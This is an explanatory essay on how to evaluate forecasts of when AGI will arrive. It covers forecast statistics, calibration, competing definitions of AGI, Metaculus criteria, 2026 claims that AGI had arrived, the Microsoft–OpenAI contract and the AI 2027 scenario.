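# How to judge forecasts of when AGI will arrive

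## What a timeline forecast claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A timeline forecast is a claim about when AGI, or some named milestone on the way to it, will arrive. AI researchers, investors, think tanks and online forecasting communities publish such claims, and governments and companies use them to plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that expert forecasts had moved over five years from mid-century towards the near term. The published dates still lie far apart. A reader who went looking in 2026 could find these:

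- 2027: one of the nine forecasts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) consists of the words "AGI 2027."
- September 2027: about 1,800 users of Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave this median date for the first "weakly general AI system" (as of late October 2026).
- Mid-2028: Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave this as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder".
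- November 2030: about 1,900 Metaculus users gave this median date for the first "general AI system", again as of late October.
- 2047: Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported this as the year by which 2,778 AI researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming humans in every possible task.
- 2050: the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported this as the median year for AGI among its panel of AI experts.

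Two of these entries have newer versions. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and his co-authors' group, wrote in August 2026 that its timelines had become slightly shorter. The 2047 date comes from an October 2023 survey by the research project AI Impacts. Its notice of the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Different events, different statistics

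Part of the 23-year gap between the first and last dates comes from forecasters predicting different events, not from disagreement about the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues define the automated coder as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone concerns one occupation at a handful of companies.

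The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much larger milestone. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panellists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system exists. An automated coder could arrive in 2028 and this kind of AGI in 2050, in which case both median forecasts would look accurate.

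Metaculus's "general AI system" is different again. Among other things it must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges are trying to expose the machine. (Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction-market site, reproduces the criteria.)

The choice of event can shift a forecast by decades. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but their 50% date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. As Sarma and colleagues point out, differences between optimists and pessimists can't explain this 69-year gap, because both dates came from the same pool of researchers. They also caution against blaming all disagreement on definitions, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations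 and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland are a small example. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, even though they had defined the event together.

The six dates also summarise beliefs in different ways. Mid-2028 is one man's median. The Metaculus dates are medians of a pooled crowd. The panel's 2050 is a conditional median, which applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The list of predictions gives neither a definition nor a probability for "AGI 2027." It might mean that AGI is certain in 2027, that 2027 is the most likely single year, or that the forecasters were predicting something they considered unlikely. The investor Benaich (2026) comments on three of the nine forecasts in the launch essay, *State of AI Report 2026*, but not on this one.

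### The arrival date as an uncertain quantity

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so it makes sense to treat the arrival date, T, as having a range of possible values. For any date t, a forecaster can give the probability that AGI will have arrived by then, which is called the cumulative probability, F(t) = P(T ≤ t). It never falls as t moves later, because if AGI has arrived by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035.

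Here is F(t) for an invented forecaster writing at the start of 2027.

| By the end of | F(t) | Added since the row above | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 2030 | 30% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 2034 | 50% | 20 points | 5 points |
| 2044 | 70% | 20 points | 2 points |
| 2064 | 90% | 20 points | 1 point |
| 2100 | 95% | 5 points | 0.14 points |
| Later than 2100, or never | – | the last 5 points | – |

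Almost every number quoted as "the" forecast comes from a table like this one, and the numbers differ a good deal. The median date is the end of 2034, when F(t) reaches 50%. The mode, or most likely single year, is earlier, with 2029 and 2030 tied at 10% each. So this forecaster could honestly call 2030 one of the two most likely years for AGI while giving a 70% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

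The mean falls later than both. If the probability in each row spreads evenly over its years, the average arrival date among the cases that arrive by 2100 is the middle of 2040. The mean is also sensitive to very late dates. If the forecaster moves the last 5% from "later than 2100, or never" to the year 2500, the mean over all cases becomes 2063, while the median does not change. If some of the 5% is "never", there is no mean over all cases, because "never" is not a date and cannot be averaged. Forecasters mostly quote medians, which avoid these problems, though there is no median either if a forecaster puts more than 50% on "never".

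A quantile is the date at which F(t) reaches a chosen level, and the median is the 50% quantile. The 80% interval runs from the 10% date to the 90% date, here from the end of 2028 to the end of 2064. That leaves a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one or none. The interval extends 30 years after the median but only six before it. Real arrival forecasts tend to be lopsided in the same way. In a reply to a reader, an author at the AI Futures Project attributed this partly to projected growth in computing power and human research labour slowing over time, which spreads the probability of a late arrival over many years.

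Published forecasts usually show only a few points of F(t), and readers need to know which ones. Metaculus gives a range in brackets with each median. In late October 2026, the range for the general AI system was 26 March 2028 to October 2036. The question page, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), labels these dates as the lower 25% and the upper 75%, so the range covers the middle half of the crowd's probability. Anyone who mistook it for an 80% interval would think the crowd was much more certain than it is. A 2025 copy of the page also showed a 1.4% probability for dates after 2199, which is the closest the question comes to giving a probability that the system will never be devised.

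The lower quartile for the weakly general system was 23 September 2026, about a month before the reading. Taken literally, the crowd gave a 25% chance that the event had already happened, even though the question was still open. Some forecasters may have believed that an existing system already met the criteria and that the site had yet to rule on it, or some may not have updated old forecasts. Either way, the written rules for deciding the question were already affecting the forecast.

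Probabilities for just two dates are much more informative than "AGI 2027", which gives no probability for any date. In August, Brendan Halstead, third author on the April update, gave his own view that there was a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. His median is therefore before 2030, and he leaves a 20% chance that an automated coder will arrive after January 2035 or never.

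### Calibration and sharpness

Rain forecasts show what it means for probabilities to be good. Suppose three forecasters cover a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100.

The first forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning, and it rains on 30% of those days. She is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often the event happens, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella.

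The second forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. On the other 80 days he gives 15%, and it rains on 12. His forecasts are as well calibrated as the first forecaster's, but they are far more useful because they are sharper, meaning closer to 0% and 100%.

The third forecaster only ever gives a 0% or 100% chance of rain. She forecasts certain rain on 30 days, and it rains on 21 of them. She forecasts certain dry weather on 70 days, and it rains on nine of them. Her forecasts are as sharp as possible but poorly calibrated, because it rained on only 70% of the days when she said it certainly would.

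For dates, sharpness means a narrow spread. An 80% interval from 2028 to 2032 is sharper than one from 2028 to 2064, but it is better only if the forecaster is calibrated. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true date about 80% of the time. AGI will arrive at most once under any one definition, so a single arrival date cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration as one sign of an immature field. Evidence about calibration has to come from other questions that resolve sooner.

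Forecasters use their judgement to balance sharpness against calibration. Halstead's computer model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident to be well calibrated, so he accepted a less sharp forecast of 60% and 80%.

### What judging is for

One reason to judge forecasts is to decide whom to rely on, but a count of successes is a weak guide because it ignores how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report does better than most by grading its old predictions in public. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018, a success rate of 48% counting only full hits as successes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting sunrises is unimpressive, so it is more informative to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. The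 RAND review advises planners to use forecasts to lay out scenarios worth preparing for, and warns against optimising around a point estimate.

Judging also lets forecasters learn from their errors, sometimes long before the event. For example, the previous model from Lifland's group gave December 2028 for an earlier milestone, a superhuman coder. Lifland set his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he could not name. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, so he also pushed the new model's dates later, but by less, since the group had tested it more thoroughly. He needed a record of both forecasts to know which way to correct and to see that his instinct had been useful.

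The third use is distinguishing a changed belief from a changed question. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028 for the weakly general system and February 2033 for the general one. By late October, the first had moved earlier by more than nine months and the second by more than two years. The questions were the same, so the crowd's belief had shifted, apart from whatever a few newcomers contributed.

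Kokotajlo's dates are easier to misread because they refer to two different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists December 2030 as his January 2026 median for AGI, which the group takes to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His April median of mid-2028 is for the automated coder. His automated-coder median had been late 2029 in January, so it moved by about a year and a half. Comparing the January AGI date with the April automated-coder date would wrongly suggest a move of two and a half years.

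A forecast's conditions can also change between versions. In August, the AI Futures Project announced that its dates are now conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The project admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming the opposite. The assumption matters in practice because, as Benaich recounts, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training this year. Some of the difference between the April and August dates may therefore reflect the changed assumption rather than new evidence.

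These uses suggest six things to look for in any timeline forecast:

1. A defined event, described precisely enough that people who disagree about AI could still agree on whether it has happened.
2. Dated probabilities, meaning at least two or three points of F(t) and the share left for never.
3. Stated conditions, such as undisrupted science or the absence of a government slowdown, and what becomes of the forecast if they fail.
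4. Scorability: a rule fixed in advance that turns the forecast and the outcome into a number.
5. Comparability over time, so that the event, the statistic and the conditions stay the same from one edition to the next, or the forecaster records each change.
6. A track record of earlier forecasts by the same people, with the misses left in, on questions that others answered too.

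## Defining AGI so that its arrival can be checked

If a forecaster predicts AGI by 2030, somebody will have to decide whether any of the AI systems of 2030 is AGI. A definition makes that decision possible if it specifies six things: which tasks the system must do, which people it must match, what it may cost, how reliably it must succeed, whether it must be on sale or may exist only in a laboratory, and who decides. None of the seven definitions compared below specifies all six.

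### Seven definitions, part by part

OpenAI's charter has one of the loosest definitions of AGI. As Sarma and colleagues summarise it, AGI means systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The AI Impacts survey's 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as arriving when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues also use HLMI for an older and much lower standard, which requires only that machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

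*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested model of human cognition. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists give to people to score AI systems. Sarma and colleagues report scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, two OpenAI models that GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded.

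The table adds the two Metaculus questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and the AI Futures Project's automated coder. A dash marks a part the definition leaves open.

| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Cost | Reliability | Where it exists | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, level unstated | – | – | – | – |
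| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Below that of human workers | – | Anywhere | – |
| Weakly general AI | Four fixed tests | A typical college-educated person | – | A pass mark for most tests | Publicly known | The question's author and two experts, if people disagree |
| General AI | Four harder tests | At least some humans | – | One demonstration is enough for two of the tests | Publicly known | Site administrators, or the author and two experts |
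| Expert panel's AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Up to five times human labour | – | On sale | More than half of the panel |
| Automated coder | Software engineering at the leading AI company | All of the company's human engineers | Left to the company | Left to the company | Inside the company | – |
| Ten-domain score | Tests in ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | – | – | Wherever testers have access | Whoever runs the tests |

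The tasks column contains some large ambiguities. "Most" economically valuable work could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid, and each reading could give a different arrival date. Paraphrases also change what is being forecast. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, which excludes plumbing, nursing and building work. A system can also get a high average score while entirely lacking one ability. If the ten domains count equally, a system with full marks in nine and no long-term memory would score 90%, and long-term memory is one of the areas where Hendrycks and colleagues found current systems to be critically weak.

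The choice of human comparison matters just as much. Metaculus's weakly general system is tested on tasks that a typical college-educated person finds easy, while the expert panel's AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional. The panel's definition also fixes the comparison at professionals' 2025 performance. Otherwise the standard would rise as professionals began to use AI in their work, and a system could improve for years without getting closer to meeting it.

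The Forecasting Research Institute gives two versions of its definition in the same post. The main text has the version in the table, while a footnote describes the first year in which a commercial system outperforms top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performance is a higher bar than the main text's 90th percentile. But the footnote has no cost limit, and it pools all non-physical work together, whereas the main text sets a quota for each occupation. A system that beat people at 97% of office tasks overall but only 80% of a psychotherapist's would fail the main text's test and might pass the footnote's. The main text is more precise, so it is the fairer version to judge the panel's 2050 median against, but a panellist who had the footnote's version in mind was forecasting a different event.

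Whether a system qualifies can depend on its cost. A system that did $50-an-hour work for $200 an hour would meet the panel's limit but would not be HLMI, which has to be cheaper than people. The cost of human work also depends on what is counted. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, which sets unfamiliar puzzle games for AI systems, includes two estimates of what a person costs. The human testers received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity, a game cost 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less.

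Most of the definitions don't specify how reliable the system must be. The panel's AGI "can outperform" professionals at a task, which might mean usually or only sometimes. The difference is large for long jobs. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a ten-step job without a mistake only 35% of the time.

Whether the system must be on sale now matters in practice too. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that, by OpenAI's account, the proof came from an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that it had not yet been independently checked. A company could therefore have a system that meets the panel's performance standard months before the panel's event happens.

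Metaculus's general question can close in three ways: someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, the developers confidently and credibly state that an existing system meets them, or the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. Under the second route, a company's statement could settle the question without a public test. In every case, the official arrival date is the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later. The weakly general question has the same rule, so a forecast date that has already passed can still turn out to be right. The panel's event, by contrast, depends on a vote, so its members are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

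### Capability, deployment and transformation

Computer scientists and economists often mean different moments when they talk about AI "arriving". Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. In the first, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, companies have integrated the capability into widely used products or workflows. In the third, AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

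A researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right, because the researcher is predicting the first stage and the economist the third. A gap of that size has a precedent in American factories, which began to adopt electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the manufacturing sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, because companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and because very capable systems might help deploy themselves.

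HLMI, the automated coder and both Metaculus questions belong to the first stage. The expert panel's AGI falls between the first and second stages, because it must be for sale but doesn't have to be in use. Some forecasters predict "transformative AI", which would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It belongs to the third stage.

Differences in stage don't explain every gap between forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts asked when machines *could be built* to do every occupation, so both of its dates, which are 69 years apart, are about capability, the first stage.

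Comparing definitions can make a disagreement look larger. Daniel Kokotajlo's January median for AGI is about two decades earlier than the panel's, even though he sets a higher bar, the level of top human experts, which should take longer to reach. The panel's AGI must also be on sale at a limited price and win a vote. Both requirements could delay it, but they seem unlikely to add 20 years. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve or whether anyone will slow it down.

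### Exact criteria and the ordinary meaning of AGI

Forecasting sites write their AGI questions around tests because two judges can agree on a test score much more easily than on whether a system is generally intelligent. But a system can pass the tests without being what people meant by AGI, and a system that fits that meaning may not pass them.

Metaculus's weakly general question has had this problem for years. In its first version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the event was simply called AGI. The system had to do four things:

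- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a person knows that "it" is the trophy.)
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers.
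- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

It also had to be a single system, able for example to explain its reasoning on an exam question, so that four specialist programs joined together would not qualify.

These criteria have become hard to apply, though they once looked exact. It is hard to verify how many SAT papers are in the training data of a model trained on much of the web, and Metaculus has since dropped its limit on them. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so the site's administrators have had to work out from old transcripts what its silver award would require. A developer whose model could master Montezuma's Revenge has little reason to use computing time to prove it. The question could stay open long after a capable system exists, or it could be resolved by a system that few people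 would call generally intelligent. Metaculus now calls the event "weakly general AI", though the tests are mostly the same.

The newer question, about the first "general AI system", has harder tests. In the copy made on 15 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the two-hour Turing test allows images and audio as well as text. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari Formula 1 car from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, and pass a programming test. An earlier wording also required at least 75% in every exam subject. The March copy doesn't include that requirement, so a system can now score below 75% in a subject and still qualify.

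Sarma and colleagues argue that this kind of narrowing probably makes crowd forecasts too early when read as forecasts of AGI, because a narrow target is easier to hit than a broad one. That seems right for the exam questions but is less clear for the question as a whole. A system that could do every office job would still fail if it could not build the car, which the expert panel's definition does not require. The Turing test could also exclude a capable system, because a judge can often identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse.

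Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* tries to measure how well Metaculus's criteria match what people mean by AGI. After the Metaculus question closes, the market resolves based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI. Traders put the chance that he will not at 76%, but the market is tiny, so the number deserves little weight. A serious forecaster could still copy the idea and give one probability that a system will meet the written criteria by some date, and another that informed people would then call that system AGI. Readers could check the first forecast and use the second to judge how well the criteria fit the concept.

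The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second one. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

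The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. A forecast that "an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would therefore have come true that day under one harness but not the other.

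There are reasonable arguments for each harness as the fairer test. People keep their memories while playing the games, which is a reason to let a model keep its reasoning. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same interface. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled, so a forecaster has to choose in advance which score to use.

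The near-perfect score also did not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on efficiency, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency of this kind to keep distinguishing humans from AI. It still did not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and real life often has neither. It had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

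### Claims that AGI is already here

Several prominent people and organisations said during 2026 that AGI had arrived. Early in the year, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote that AGI "is here, now", as Tree of Woe recounted in *Well, That Happened Fast*. Sequoia meant agents that can work on long tasks, which it called "functionally AGI", and in the same passage it called the definition of AGI elusive. A few weeks later, a comment article in the journal *Nature* argued that existing systems are generally intelligent. It started from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

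Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then told an interviewer that AGI had been achieved. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* explains that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there".

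Both men went further in September. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman welcomed his audience to "the AGI era", and three days later Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society, and The Hornet's *Special Edition* notes that Brockman conceded the term was a "gray, fuzzy thing". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) adds that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI, and reads Brockman's remark as a claim about how people may one day look back on this period.

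The clearest denial came earlier, when Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones. They said people redefine the term when they announce AGI on the strength of test scores or define it by the share of paid work a machine can do. The objection to defining AGI by paid work would also apply to OpenAI's charter and the expert panel's definition, so these critics could reject even a unanimous vote by the panel.

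Their own standard is hard to apply because "robust, flexible competence" has no pass mark. Gary Marcus, one of the three, has set one elsewhere with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They proposed ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society reports that Marcus pointed to these tasks when he answered Huang. Scepticism is much more useful to a forecaster when it comes with a pass mark, because it can then be shown to be wrong.

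In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser found that other researchers disagree because they care about different properties. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates how general a system is from how capable it is. The first large language models were general though barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. If generality is the standard, AGI arrived several years ago, as he and Peter Norvig said in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, wants a system that learns from far less data than a person does, which rules out today's models. Another pioneer, Ben Goertzel, has used Astra and finds that it helps him work faster but lacks a creative spark.

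These disputes would continue even if everyone agreed about what Astra can do. The answer to "has AGI arrived?" in the autumn of 2026 depends on the definition:

- Under Agüera y Arcas's standard, it had arrived by 2023.
- Under the OpenAI charter, nobody can say until someone decides how to measure "most" economically valuable work.
- Both Metaculus questions were still open in late October.
- The expert panel gave its median of 2050 in April and May, before Astra's release.
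- The automated coder had probably not arrived. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave it no more than a 10% chance of existing before January 2027.

A forecaster who predicted "AGI by 2026" without defining AGI could now claim success by accurately quoting Huang, and a critic could call the same forecast a failure by quoting Marcus just as accurately.

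The Metaculus questions' requirement that a single system meet all the criteria matters here too. People cited the Navier–Stokes proof alongside the claims about Astra, although a model other than Astra had produced the proof. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with abilities that a company has shown only across several systems.

### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial reason to want a clear answer on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because Microsoft's rights under their partnership depended partly on it. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, since a declaration could have let OpenAI end or change those rights.

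On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft (2025) stated that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until the panel verified AGI. According to the terms that Willison (2026) collected, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so it made sense to give the decision to outsiders. But the joint announcement introduced the panel in a single sentence, quoted by TechRadar, that contained no criteria.

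The agreement also included a simpler threshold. OpenAI explained that if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before any declaration, limits on computing power would apply to the models. Sarma and colleagues find such thresholds attractive because computing power is comparatively easy to observe, but they call them crude because the same amount of computing can produce systems of very different ability.

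The panel's role in the revenue share lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the deal, as Willison records. OpenAI's payments are capped and now run through 2030 whatever happens to its technology. Directions on Microsoft (2026) concludes that the "until AGI" condition is gone.

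The companies replaced a disputable event with a calendar date. Forecasters of AGI cannot do the same, but they can publish the standard for judging whether it has arrived. The October announcement was weak because it named a type of judge without publishing the standard that judge would apply.

### Forecasting narrower milestones

Some researchers would rather forecast specific capabilities than AGI. They argue that AI will have many of its effects before it reaches general intelligence. A system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biological research without meeting any definition in the table, and several AI companies have written safety rules that apply when a model reaches particular dangerous capabilities. HLMI may be an especially poor guide to action, because machines will be able to do most tasks for some time before they can do *every* task better and more cheaply than people.

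Narrower milestones also give planners something to act on. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise any assumption of long timelines if AI systems can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. They describe war games from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. A list of specific capabilities would have left those participants less room for different interpretations.

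Even a milestone as narrow as the automated coder is hard to observe, because no company is likely to have to choose between its human engineers and its AI. Lifland and colleagues therefore look for measurable substitutes. They used to rely on the length of coding task that an AI can complete, but they aren't sure what length would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would.

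Kokotajlo and his colleagues now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, and in their simplest model Kokotajlo sets the threshold at a 20-fold speed-up. A study by the research organisation METR put the current speed-up at 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR itself considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of four times, and Kokotajlo estimates two.

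Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland still disagree about when the automated coder will arrive. In August their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, respectively, and their 90% dates ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. They all use the same definition, so these gaps come from different beliefs about AI progress.

One objection to narrow milestones is that they make forecasts easier to score by leaving out what people who ask about AGI want to know, which is when machines will be able to do almost anything a person can do. AI ability is uneven, so a company might automate its programmers and find that the same system is a poor manager or teacher. One model nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark without convincing the benchmark's creators that it was AGI.

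That objection is strong against anyone who forecasts only the milestone, but weaker if the forecaster also states how the milestone relates to AGI. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by the end of 2029, and a 90% chance that AGI, as the expert panel defines it, will follow within five years of the coder's arrival. If the coder arrives in 2028 and there is still no AGI at the end of 2033, the first forecast looks good and the second looks bad. Readers would then know that the forecaster had understood progress in coding better than how that progress leads to AGI.

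## What a single year leaves out

Forecasters who agree on what counts as AGI can still name the same year and mean different things by it. Suppose someone predicts "AGI in 2033". If 2033 is their median, they see a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after 2033 or never. If it is their mode, the single most likely year, they could put the chance of AGI by the end of 2033 below 30%. It could also be a conditional mean, the average arrival date across only those futures in which AGI arrives, or a deadline by which they are nearly certain that AGI will exist.

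In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes that most people take a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics might hope people take it as the median. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, as it stood in early 2026, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. "AGI in 2028" and "AGI in 2030" would both have been honest summaries of this forecast. Ord thinks almost anyone who heard the median given as "four years" would have understood something like three to five years.

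A mean arrival year doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks it is that AGI will never arrive. If that probability is above zero, the mean over all cases is undefined, or infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date, so the forecaster has to use a conditional mean, which averages only the cases where AGI arrives. Someone who gives "never" a 1% probability and someone who gives it 60% could therefore both quote 2040, even though the second thinks AGI will probably never arrive.

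An early survey shows how far very late dates can raise the mean above the median. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 by what year they saw a 50% chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so changing a single answer from 2040 to 5000 would have raised the mean by more than 17 years and hardly moved the median.

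Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Seven people ticked it for the 50% year and 28 people, or 16.5%, for the 90% year. Those 28 people gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would never exist, and the published 90% median of 2075 doesn't reflect their doubt.

### The year in AI 2027

The best-known forecast with a year in its title is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of AI development told in short instalments. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December. Many readers took the title to mean that AI Futures Project expected AGI in 2027.

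When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, but their medians were "somewhat longer", according to a note they added to the foreword in November 2025. The AI Futures Project has since listed those medians, which in April 2025 were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland.

Co-author Scott Alexander had said much the same at the launch. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), he suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies only about a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster. The two descriptions are compatible because the most likely single year can come well before the median.

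The choice of 2027 was partly an accident. It was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and he moved his median to 2028 only in February 2025, when changing the dates in a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. Lifland explained this in the discussion below Ord's essay, where a reader had said the choice felt a bit disingenuous. He replied that picking the mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are transparent about it.

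The group only partly met Lifland's second condition. Alexander was open about the medians on launch day, but the AI Futures Project later conceded that it had not reported them very prominently. The project says several newspapers then compared the old mode with a newer model's output, or with Kokotajlo's newer medians, and so exaggerated how far he had pushed back his forecast. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

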